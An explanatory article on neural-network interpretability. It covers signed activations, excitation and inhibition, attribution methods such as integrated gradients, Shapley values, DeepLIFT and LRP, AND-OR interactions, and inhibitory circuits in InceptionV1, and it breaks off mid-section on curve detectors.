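# Signed and continuous neuron activations: excitation, inhibition and the problem of finding what triggers an output

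## Why a neuron's triggers cannot be read off its inputs

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines a list of numbers into one number and passes it to neurons in later layers. Training sets the rules for combining them by adjusting numbers inthe network, billions of them in a large language model, until the network's outputs are good. Engineers don't write these rules themselves, so even when the network works, they have no list of what each neuron is for.

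Interpretability researchers often ask what triggered a unit or a whole network's output: which words in a prompt, which patches of an image or which earlier units made the value high. Even for one unit, inspecting every input and weight does not readily answer this question. Some inputs push the unit up while others push it down, many of the numbers can be negative, and the effect of one input on the output depends on the values of the rest. All of these difficulties can arise in a single unit with three inputs.

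### What a unit computes

Take a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias

The result z is the unit's pre-activation. The unit applies an activation function f to z and outputs y = f(z), its activation. The weights and bias stay fixed after training, while the inputs change with every prompt or image. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, which a single layer could also do.

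The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the simplest activation function in wide use. It computes max(z, 0), where z is the pre-activation, so positive values pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. Later units therefore receive the same value, zero, whether the pre-activation was −0.1 or −50.

Many newer networks use smoother functions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They made the chance of zeroing depend on the pre-activation z, multiplying z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise, where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at most z. The GELU is the average result, zΦ(z). At z = 3, Φ(z) is about 0.999, so the unit behaves almost exactly like a ReLU. At z = −1, Φ(z) is about 0.16, so the unit outputs about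 −0.16, where a ReLU would output 0. The GELU's lowest value is about −0.17, near z = −0.75.

The sigmoid-weighted linear unit, or SiLU, has much the same shape as the GELU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. Once a SiLU unit's pre-activation is below −1.28, lowering it further raises the activation back towards zero. The same happens with the GELU below its own minimum.

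Both functions spread because networks that used them performed a little better. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a median error of 20.74% with GELU and 21.77% with ReLU. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on agents that play Atari games, names the language models BERT and GPT as GELU's most notable applications. But both functions also make a network harder to interpret, because zero is no longer the lowest possible output and a neuron that would be off under ReLU can still pass a small negative value to the next layer.

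### Excitation and inhibition in nerve cells

The terms "excitation" (pushing up) and "inhibition" (pushing down) come from physiology. Sherrington (1932), in *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, recounts how physiologists found a nerve that stopped its muscle from contracting when they stimulated it. The observation seemed too strange to believe and was accepted only ten years later, in 1848, for the vagus nerve and the heart. In 1863 Setschenov found signs of inhibition inside the nervous system when he stimulated a frog's midbrain and its limb reflexes weakened.

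Sherrington could measure inhibition only by its effect on excitation, a difficulty that interpretability researchers would recognise. He repeatedly evoked a standard muscle twitch and recorded how much smaller it became when an inhibitory stimulus came first. The same inhibitory stimulus that suppressed a response to weak excitation failed to suppress the response to strong excitation. He concluded that the two influences add algebraically at the individual nerve cell, as positive and negative numbers do. He also found inhibition in the spinal reflex that bends the leg, which seems to be purely excitatory. A second stimulus, usually 0.3 to 1.2 seconds after the first, produced a smaller twitch because the first had left inhibition behind it.

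Thirty years later physiologists could record this addition from inside the cell. *The ionic mechanism of postsynaptic inhibition* (Eccles, 1963) describes recordings made with fine glass electrodes in motoneurones, the large cells that drive muscles. An impulse arriving at an excitatory synapse reduces the electrical charge across the cell's membrane. These reductions add up, and Eccles's example cell fired whenever the total reached 18 millivolts. An impulse arriving at an inhibitory synapse increases the charge, and these increases also add up. Excitation that would have fired the cell by itself fell short of the threshold when inhibition came just before it.

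A unit's pre-activation roughly corresponds to this running total, and its bias plays the role of the threshold, but the analogy fails in two ways.

Biological neurons mostly send signals of one sign, a pattern known as Dale's principle. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in network terms as each neuron having either all positive or all negative weights to the neurons it feeds. *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons* (Pelkey, Calvigioni and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all neurons in the cortex either excite their targets with the transmitter glutamate or inhibit them with the transmitter GABA, but that one class of cell in the mouse hippocampus releases both. Inhibition normally dominates in these cells, but excitation became the stronger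 signal when the researchers blocked the enzyme that turns glutamate into GABA or restricted the vitamin B6 that the enzyme needs.

A unit in an artificial network normally excites some later units and inhibits others, which is rare for a neuron in the brain. For example, a unit with an activation of 2 might feed one later unit through a weight of 2 and another through a weight of −3, adding 4 to the first unit's input and subtracting 6 from the second's. Classifying such a unit as excitatory or inhibitory therefore makes little sense.

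The analogy also fails because an artificial unit's activation can be negative. A nerve impulse either arrives or does not, and it is never negative, so the type of synapse determines whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, a negative activation times a negative weight is positive, so the sign of the weight alone does not determine the effect. An input makes an **excitatory contribution** when its weight times its activation is positive, and an **inhibitory contribution** when the product is negative. The same input can therefore switch from one to the other between prompts. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, go further and call excitation and inhibition "properties of paths, not units", since one unit can raise an output by one route through the network and lower it by another.

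Engineers might try to remove the problem by building networks that obey Dale's principle. Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, under this constraint and let training choose the sign of each unit. The constrained networks matched ordinary ones on a set of 20 cognitive tasks. They were also easier to interpret on a task that required choosing the stronger of two noisy signals, because units mostly excited others that preferred the same answer and mostly inhibited those that preferred the opposite one. The ordinary network showed no such clear division. However, earlier attempts of this kind often trained badly or performed worse, and most networks in use have no such constraint. Fixing the signs of the weights would also not be enough in a network whose activations can go negative.

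### One unit worked through

Consider a unit with three inputs:

y = ReLU(2*a* + 2*b* − 3*c* − 1)

For now, each input is either 0 or 1. The table gives the pre-activation and the resulting activation. The last two columns show the activation if the same unit used GELU or SiLU.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
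| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *c* at 0, either *a* or *b* is enough to turn the unit on. They are **substitutable inputs**, and the unit behaves like a logical OR, except that its output is larger when both are present. With *c* at 1, the ReLU unit stays off whatever *a* and *b* are. This is a **veto**, an inhibitory contribution that keeps a unit off even though its excitatory inputs are present. Liu and colleagues point to a biological case in the retina, where some cells respond to a moving object but not to the whole-scene motion caused by eye movements. All motion excites these cells, but inhibition vetoes the response when the motion is the same across the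 visual field.

Suppose the bias changes from −1 to −3 and the weights stay the same. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the pre-activation is −1 and the unit is off. With both at 1, it is 1 and the unit is on. The inputs *a* and *b* are now **jointly required inputs**, and the OR has become an AND. Because the weights are the same in both units, the connections from *a* and *b* are not enough to tell the units apart.

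Logic of this kind dates from the first artificial neurons. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a neuron that fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active together, and they built OR, AND and "this but not that" from such neurons. They assumed absolute inhibition, in which a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing regardless of the other inputs. They also considered relative inhibition, which only raises the number of active excitatory synapses a neuron needs to fire. They proved that, ignoring timing, networks with either kind of inhibition can compute the same things. Adding enough inhibitory synapses to outweigh any possible excitation makes relative inhibition absolute.

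That argument depends on signals being all-or-nothing. In the worked example with bias −1, a weight of −3 on *c* is just enough to keep the unit off, because *a* and *b* together can raise the pre-activation no higher than 3. If inputs can take any value, the veto can fail. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, the pre-activation is 4 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the unit is on even though *c* is active. A more negative weight on *c* would only raise the value of *a* at which the veto fails, since a large enough *a* can overcome any fixed weight.

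The AND description also fails for some input values. With the bias still at −3, *a* = 2, and *b* and *c* at 0, the pre-activation is 4 − 3 = 1, so *a* alone is again enough to turn the unit on. With *a* and *b* both at 0.7 and *c* at 0, the pre-activation is −0.2, so the unit is off even though both "required" inputs are present. When *c* is 0, the unit tests whether *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5 at this bias, and whether it exceeds 0.5 at a bias of −1. The same test may fit the description AND over one range of inputs and OR over another.

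An input with a negative weight can also turn the unit on. If the bias is −1 again, *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is −1, the pre-activation is −3 × −1 − 1 = 2, so y = 2. Here *c* alone turned the unit on, so labelling it inhibitory because of its weight or the table above would get its effect backwards.

Inputs as negative as −1 can come from data centred on zero, from any layer that sums its inputs without applying an activation function afterwards, and from the gated neurons of many current language models, which multiply two signals together and can reach large negative activations. They cannot come from plain GELU neurons, whose activations never fall below −0.17, or plain SiLU neurons, whose activations never fall below −0.28.

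### Three questions about any output

These variations on one unit leave three separate questions to answer before anyone can say what triggered an output.

Whether a negative weight raises or lowers a unit's input depends on the sign of the incoming activation. Likewise, the effect of a negative activation on a later unit depends on the sign of the weight connecting them. Smooth activation functions add a complication, as the table shows. With all inputs at 0, the SiLU version of the unit outputs −0.27. Turning on *c* alone makes an inhibitory contribution of −3, yet the output rises to −0.07. This inhibition would slightly increase the input to a later unit with a positive weight on this one. The effect is small here, but a large outgoing weight would amplify it.

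An input's contribution also does not show whether the input was necessary for the output. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *c* is 0. With a bias of −1, the unit would still have come on if either *a* or *b* alone had been 0, so neither was necessary. With a bias of −3, both were necessary. Yet *a* and *b* each make the same excitatory contribution of 2 in both cases. Whether an input is necessary depends on how far the total is above zero and on what else keeps it there.

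An inactive input can still matter if it would have changed the output had it been active. When *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, *c* contributes exactly zero, so a list of the active inputs would omit it, but the unit is on only because *c* is absent. If inputs are 0 or 1, someone who studied only the occasions when the unit fired would never see *c* active. Sherrington needed a background of excitation to observe inhibition, but a researcher who looks only at cases where excitation succeeded finds no inhibition to study.

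### Ablation, attribution, feature and circuit

Researchers use four further terms when they put these questions to real networks.

**Ablation** means removing part of a network's computation, usually by overwriting an activation with zero or its average value, and measuring how the output changes. In the worked unit with bias −1 and *a* = *b* = 1, setting *a* to zero lowers y from 3 to 1, so the unit stays on. Setting *c* to zero when it is already 0 changes nothing.

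An **attribution** is a score for how much an input or an internal unit contributed to an output. Weight times activation is about the simplest one, and in the example it gives *a* and *b* equal scores whether either one is enough alone or both are required.

A **feature** is a direction in a layer's activations, or a unit of a separately trained dictionary, that researchers take to represent one concept, such as a car wheel or a person's name. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's units. Researchers often study features instead of single neurons because a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

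A **circuit** is a small part of a network's computation graph that is said to carry out a particular task. The graph shows which parts of the network feed into which others. The evidence for a circuit comes from the inputs researchers tested it on. If *c* happened to be 0 in every test, a circuit made of only *a* and *b* would match the worked unit perfectly in those tests, but it would give the wrong answer when *a* and *c* were both 1.

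## How attribution scores treat AND, OR, sums and vetoes

Researchers have devised more careful attribution scores than weight times activation, and four small functions of two inputs bring out how they differ:

- *ab*, a logical AND
- *a* + *b* − *ab*, a logical OR
- *a* + *b*, a plain sum
- *a*(1 − *b*), a veto of *a* by *b*

All four functions equal 0 at a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), AND and OR equal 1, the sum equals 2 and the veto equals 0. An attribution method must divide the change from the baseline between *a* and *b*. In the formulas below, v(*a*) is the output when *a* has its actual value and *b* stays at the baseline, v(*b*) is the reverse, v(*a*, *b*) is the output when both have their actual values, and v(∅) is the output when both stay at the baseline.

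### Five scores for two inputs

The most direct test is ablation, which sets one input back to its baseline value, so *a* scores v(*a*, *b*) − v(*b*). The opposite test starts with every input at its baseline and switches on one, so *a* scores v(*a*) − v(∅). The two tests are called noising and denoising, respectively, when applied to a language model's internal values.

Gradient times input takes less computation, because one backward pass through the network scores every input. Each input's score is its value times the gradient, *a* × ∂f/∂*a*, where the gradient is the slope of the output as that one input changes slightly, measured at the actual input. The method implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

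Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input. They called the method integrated gradients. For a baseline value *a*′, the score is

(*a* − *a*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂*a* d*t*

where the slope is taken at the point a fraction *t* of the way along the straight line from baseline to input. For the AND, the slope with respect to *a* is *b*. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both inputs equal *t*, and the average of *t* between 0 and 1 is 1/2. For the OR, the slope is 1 − *b*, and the average of 1 − *t* is also 1/2.

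The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes when its turn comes. With *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S)]

summed over every set S of other inputs. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the removal score and the adding score.

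In the table, each pair gives the score of *a* and then of *b*. The last column is explained further on.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Remove one | Add one | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: *ab* | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | +1 |
| OR: *a* + *b* − *ab* | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | −1 |
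| Sum: *a* + *b* | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Veto: *a*(1 − *b*) | 0 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (½, −½) | (½, −½) | −1 |

Gradient times input matches removal in every row because each function is linear in one input when the other stays fixed, so the slope is constant as that input changes. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also agree on such functions, as Liu and colleagues note for the path scores they build on integrated gradients. Most networks are not linear in each input, and the agreement can then break down badly.

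### Saturation and additive completeness

Removal gives both inputs of the OR a score of zero, although only they could have raised the output from 0 to 1. This failure is called saturation. Either input alone brings the output to its maximum, so removing the other makes no difference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*). At (1, 1), the output stays at 1 if either input drops to 0. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient times input fails in the same way.

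On the AND, removal makes the opposite error, giving two scores that add up to 2 when the output is only 1. Both errors come from the product *ab*. Removing either input destroys the whole product, so the removal scores count it twice. Switching on one input alone leaves the product at zero, so the adding scores omit it. Liu and colleagues found the same double counting and omission when they compared such tests on the paths of a toy network that computes *a* + *b* − *ab*.

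Integrated gradients and the Shapley value avoid both errors because their scores always sum to the change in output from the baseline, a property called **additive completeness**. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning. A score of 1/2 represents half a unit of output, and a negative score represents a reduction.

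But AND and OR get identical scores in the table, and so would the average (*a* + *b*)/2, in which the inputs do not interact. No other formula for the scores could fix this. Once the baseline output is set to zero, a function of two inputs that are each present or absent has three free values, v(*a*), v(*b*) and v(*a*, *b*), and two scores cannot represent all three. With ten inputs, ten scores must represent 1,023 values.

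### The interaction term

The missing information for two inputs is one further number:

v(*a*, *b*) − v(*a*) − v(*b*) + v(∅)

The **Harsanyi dividend** of a pair, a term from game theory, measures how much the pair does beyond what its members do alone. Game theorists usually set v(∅), the value with no inputs present, to 0. The dividend is +1 for the AND, where neither input does anything alone, and −1 for the OR, where the two inputs together do one unit less than the sum of their separate effects. For two inputs, it also equals the removal score minus the adding score, so running both tests is enough to find it.

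The veto has an interaction term of −1, as the OR does, but their Shapley values differ. They are (½, ½) for the OR and (½, −½) for the veto. The Shapley value gives each input its effect alone plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, a result that *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) restates for neural networks. In both cases, each input's share of the interaction is −½. Each input of the OR has an effect of 1 alone, so both get ½. In the veto, *a* has an effect of 1 alone and *b* has none, so *a* gets ½ and *b* gets −½.

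A positive interaction does not prove that both inputs are required. With *c* at 0 and a bias of −1, the ReLU unit from earlier behaves like an OR, yet the interaction between *a* and *b* is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. The interaction is also +1 at a bias of −3, where the unit behaves like an AND. Two excitatory inputs to a single ReLU unit cannot have a negative interaction, because the slope of a ReLU does not fall as its pre-activation rises. An OR with a ceiling, like the one in Shrikumar and colleagues' example, needs a ReLU whose output is subtracted. To recognise inputs that can substitute for each other, a researcher has to look at v(*a*) and v(*b*) as well as the interaction.

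For larger sets the dividend generalises to an alternating sum. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, write it as

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

over all subsets T of S. The output change is the sum of these terms over all sets of inputs, so nothing is lost.

In the unit ReLU(2*a* + 2*b* − 3*c* − 1), when all three inputs are 1, *c* vetoes the other two and the output is 0. The terms are +1 for *a*, +1 for *b*, 0 for *c*, +1 for *a* and *b* together, −1 for *a* and *c*, −1 for *b* and *c*, and −1 for all three. Each positive term is cancelled by the term for the same inputs plus *c*, so the seven terms add up to zero. The Shapley values are 2/3 for *a*, 2/3 for *b* and −4/3 for *c*, which is a fair description of a veto.

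Integrated gradients gives all three inputs a score of zero. A fraction *t* of the way from the baseline, the pre-activation is 2*t* + 2*t* − 3*t* − 1 = *t* − 1, which is negative until *t* = 1. The unit is therefore off along the whole line, and its slope is zero. The scores still satisfy completeness because they sum to the output change of zero, so a method can satisfy completeness and miss a veto.

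### DeepLIFT: separate accounts for the two signs

Shrikumar and colleagues tried to catch such cases with DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards from the output to the inputs. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, called the reference, and attributes the difference to the inputs. Rescale, its simpler rule for activation functions, divides the change in a unit's activation by the change in its pre-activation, then multiplies every input's contribution, positive or negative, by that same ratio.

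"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" gives an example where its own Rescale rule goes wrong. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs, min(*a*, *b*), as *a* − max(0, *a* − *b*), where the max term is a hidden unit. Let *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, with a reference of zero for both. The hidden unit receives +3 from *a* and −2 from *b*, so its pre-activation and activation are both 1. Their ratio is 1, so Rescale passes on +3 for *a* and −2 for *b* unchanged. The output subtracts the hidden unit, so *a* gets 3 − 3 = 0 and *b* gets 2. All the credit goes to the smaller input, although raising either input alone from the reference would have left the output at zero. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, (0, 2).

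The RevealCancel rule keeps the positive and the negative contributions apart and asks what each group does with and without the other. In the example it takes these steps:

1. The positive group, +3, raises the hidden unit from 0 to 3 if it arrives first. If the negative group is already there, it raises the pre-activation from −2 to 1 and the activation from 0 to 1. The average effect is (3 + 1)/2 = 2.
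2. The negative group, −2, does nothing if it arrives first, because the ReLU is already at zero. If it arrives second, it lowers the activation from 3 to 1. The average effect is (0 − 2)/2 = −1.
3. The hidden unit's activation of 1 now splits into +2 from *a* and −1 from *b*.
4. After the subtraction at the output, *a* has 3 − 2 = 1 and *b* has 1.

Each input receives half of the minimum, as it would under the Shapley value. RevealCancel is in effect a Shapley calculation with two players, the excitatory group and the inhibitory group, no matter how many inputs the unit has.

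Rescale gives every input to the vetoed three-input unit a score of zero, because the activation did not change. RevealCancel gives +1.5 to the excitatory group and −1.5 to the inhibitory group, so *a* and *b* get 0.75 each and *c* gets −1.5. These scores are close to the Shapley values and, in a large network, take a small fraction of the computation.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on a network trained partly to compute an AND, by detecting DNA sequences that contained both of two patterns. They generated sequences 200 letters long and inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter contained neither, and the rest contained one. On the AND task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern no positive score. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected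 layer corrected this. In the convolutional layers, Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale, because a unit that stays below its threshold there may be receiving only noise, and RevealCancel assigns scores to the noise as well.

A common objection to DeepLIFT is that it lacks implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* makes the same point about layer-wise relevance propagation. This matters a good deal when explaining a prediction in terms of pixels, but less when studying the inside of one particular network, because whether excitation and inhibition cancel within a unit is a fact about the implementation.

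### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than DeepLIFT. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) argued that the slope of a function at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. They proposed starting with the output value, which they called relevance, and distributing it backward layer by layer while keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions.

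Suppose a ReLU unit without a bias receives contributions of +4, +2 and −5, so its activation is 1, and its relevance is also 1. LRP's basic rule assigns the inputs scores of +4, +2 and −5. If the negative contribution were −5.9, the activation would be only 0.1, and the same relevance of 1 would produce scores of +40, +20 and −59. The scores become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. Apart from adjustments for numerical stability, this version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, which *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes as producing poor explanations because gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

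A later rule weights the two signs separately. As *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* gives it for a classifier of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, an input receives

[(1 + β) × its share of the positive total − β × its share of the negative total] × the unit's relevance

The user picks β. With β = 1, the contributions +4, +2 and −5 become about +1.33, +0.67 and −1. With β = 0, they become about +0.67, +0.33 and 0, so the explanation omits the inhibitory input. Both sets of scores sum to 1, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. The scores don't show a successful veto at any β, because a ReLU unit that is off contributes nothing to the next layer and so receives no relevance to pass back to its inputs.

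Deng and colleagues compared such rules by first proving that fourteen attribution methods all distribute the effects of single inputs and of interactions between inputs, but in different proportions. They then required that each input keep its own effect and that each interaction's effect be distributed in full, only among the inputs involved. The Shapley value, integrated gradients and Rescale meet these requirements. The two-sign LRP rule does not, because it can give an input with a positive contribution part of an interaction that involves only inputs with negative contributions. The requirements don't specify how to divide an interaction's effect among its inputs, however, and Rescale and integrated gradients meet them even though they give the vetoed unit's inputs nothing.

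RevealCancel and the β rule belong mainly to the period of image classifiers and small genomic networks. In language models, LRP is still used as part of other methods. *RelP* (2025) builds on attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in activation by a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. RelP computes that gradient with LRP rules instead of the ordinary ones. One optional rule favours positive contributions over negative ones, and a "half rule" handles neurons that multiply two signals. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP to score the components of language models. Integrated gradients is also still used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of axioms uniquely determine it, though each set fixes the class of methods and the straight path in advance.

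### AND-OR interactions in trained networks

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University takes the other approach to the AND-OR problem, keeping the interactions without requiring a single score for each part of the input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) approximates a network's output on an input, and on every version of it with some parts masked, as a sum of AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect when every part in a set is unmasked, and an OR interaction adds its effect when at least one is. The effects can be positive or negative.

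An OR of any number of inputs needs only one OR term. With AND terms alone, an OR of two inputs needs three terms, with coefficients +1, +1 and −1, and an OR of ten inputs needs 1,023. Similarly, *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that an AND of *d* inputs, which is a single AND term, takes 2^*d* terms in the Fourier representation that computer scientists often use for such functions.

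Zhang and colleagues choose the effects with the smallest total absolute size that still match the network's output on every masked version within a small tolerance. They applied this to four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), to PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes, and to language models of the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families with up to 14 billion parameters. They reduced each image or prompt to ten parts, such as image regions or phrases, and each 3D shape to nine. Out of roughly 2,000 possible interactions among ten parts, an average of 10.2 to 79.1 had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 largest were enough to reproduce the outputs on all masked versions with an R² of about 0.997. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar count, typically no more than about 50 per sample.

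Some interactions recur across inputs. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise eyeglasses, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83% of the noticeable ones found in individual faces. In two copies of VGG-16 trained on separate halves of a dataset, 42.7% of the positive interaction effect in one copy also appeared in the other, but only 31.6% of the negative effect. Positive and negative interactions also largely cancelled. Summing the interactions of each size before taking absolute values left on average 38% of their total strength in the language models and 25% in the image classifiers.

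So a short list of interactions can summarise how a network responds to masking ten parts of an input, but it may not describe how the network computes its output. The group's papers and the arithmetic of the four functions give several reasons for caution, though no independent group appears to have published a rebuttal.

The minimisation does not always have a single answer. The veto can be written as *a* − (*a* AND *b*) or as (*a* OR *b*) − *b*. Both descriptions use two terms of size 1, so the minimisation does not favour either. The plain sum is ambiguous too, since *a* + *b* equals (*a* AND *b*) + (*a* OR *b*). In these cases, it is hard to justify calling a particular AND or OR a "primitive inference pattern", as Zhang and colleagues do.

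Their explanation of why interactions are few also assumes that the output rises, on average, as more parts of the input are unmasked. The veto violates this assumption because its average output is 0 with no inputs, 1/2 with one and 0 with two. The group found that its assumptions hold for most samples. This is plausible when the output is a network's confidence in the correct answer, but less so when it is the activation of an internal unit that a veto has turned off.

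Another weakness is that a small disturbance in the output may change the extracted interactions substantially, especially the large ones, as *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) acknowledges. The method therefore learns a noise term and removes it. Zhang and colleagues also concede that AND-OR interactions are one possible representation among others and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. The interactions are properties of the whole network, so they do not show which neurons carry them out.

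### The cost of interactions and the choice of baseline

Computing exact interaction terms for *n* inputs takes 2^*n* runs of the network, one for each combination of present and masked inputs. Ten inputs need 1,024 runs. For one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 25 blocks. This would have required over 33 million runs per image, so they merged neighbouring blocks to get 13 inputs and 8,192 runs. Exact computation is infeasible for a prompt of a few hundred words.

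Faster methods assume that most interactions are zero. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) showed that if only K interactions matter and each involves at most *t* inputs, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to K*t* log *n*. *SPEX* (2025) uses sparsity to handle about 1,000 inputs to a language model, but needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) cut that about tenfold by using the fact that, in language models, an interaction among several inputs usually comes with interactions among some smaller groups of those inputs. The vetoed three-input unit fits that pattern, but a pure AND does not, because its inputs have no effect alone.

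Every score except the bare gradient also depends on the baseline. If the baseline for the AND is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), all the credit goes to *a*, because *b* never changes. Common baselines are a black image for image classifiers and a zero vector for text. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequencies of the four letters, or averaged over several shuffled copies of the sequence. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) acknowledges that some models may have no input that represents the absence of features, and that scores of this kind may be unsuitable for them.

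The baseline also determines whether an absent input can get any credit. Consider the veto *a*(1 − *b*) at the input (1, 0), where the output is 1 because *a* is present and *b* is absent. Against the baseline (0, 0), all five scores give *a* the full 1 and *b* nothing. Against (0, 1), the output becomes 1 only if *a* is switched on and *b* is switched off, so the function is an AND of these two changes, with Shapley values of (½, ½) and an interaction of +1. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same swap of present and absent to turn OR interactions into AND interactions. A researcher who suspects that an output depends on something missing from the input has to choose a baseline that contains it.

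## Inhibition in an image classifier: car, curve and banana detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Researchers at OpenAI spent thousands of hours examining its neurons and the weights between them, and found inhibition in several of the circuits they traced.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit takes input from a small window of the image and applies the same weights wherever that window is. The connection between two kinds of unit is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. For example, a wheel detector can excite a later unit when the wheel is at the bottom of the later unit's window and inhibit it when the wheel is at the top. Because a ReLU follows each layer, a negative weight between layers can only inhibit, which makes InceptionV1 simpler to study than a network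 with GELU or SiLU neurons.

### Wheels below, windows above

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network. Window detectors in earlier layers excite it from the top of its view and inhibit it from the bottom, while wheel detectors do the reverse.

A simplified version, with made-up weights, shows what the inhibition adds:

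z = windows above − windows below + wheels below − wheels above − 1

An ordinary car, with an activation of 1 for the windows above and 1 for the wheels below, gives z = 1, so the unit is on. An upside-down car gives z = −3. The unit would stay off even without the negative weights, because none of the car's parts is in a place that excites it. An office building is harder to rule out. If its rows of windows produce an activation of 3 both above and below, z is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 and the unit stays off. Without the negative weights, z would be 2, and the unit would respond more strongly to the building than to the ordinary car.

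The same network contains a circuit for dog heads, in which two mirrored pathways detect heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later neurons then respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since a neuron could have detected dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. They note that the mutual inhibition makes the circuit somewhat like an exclusive-or (left or right, but not both).

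### Curves and opposing curves

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Those in layer mixed3b respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a particular orientation. They receive input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from simpler detectors with a similar orientation are positive along the curve, so the later neuron in effect checks for a matching tangent at each point. The weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

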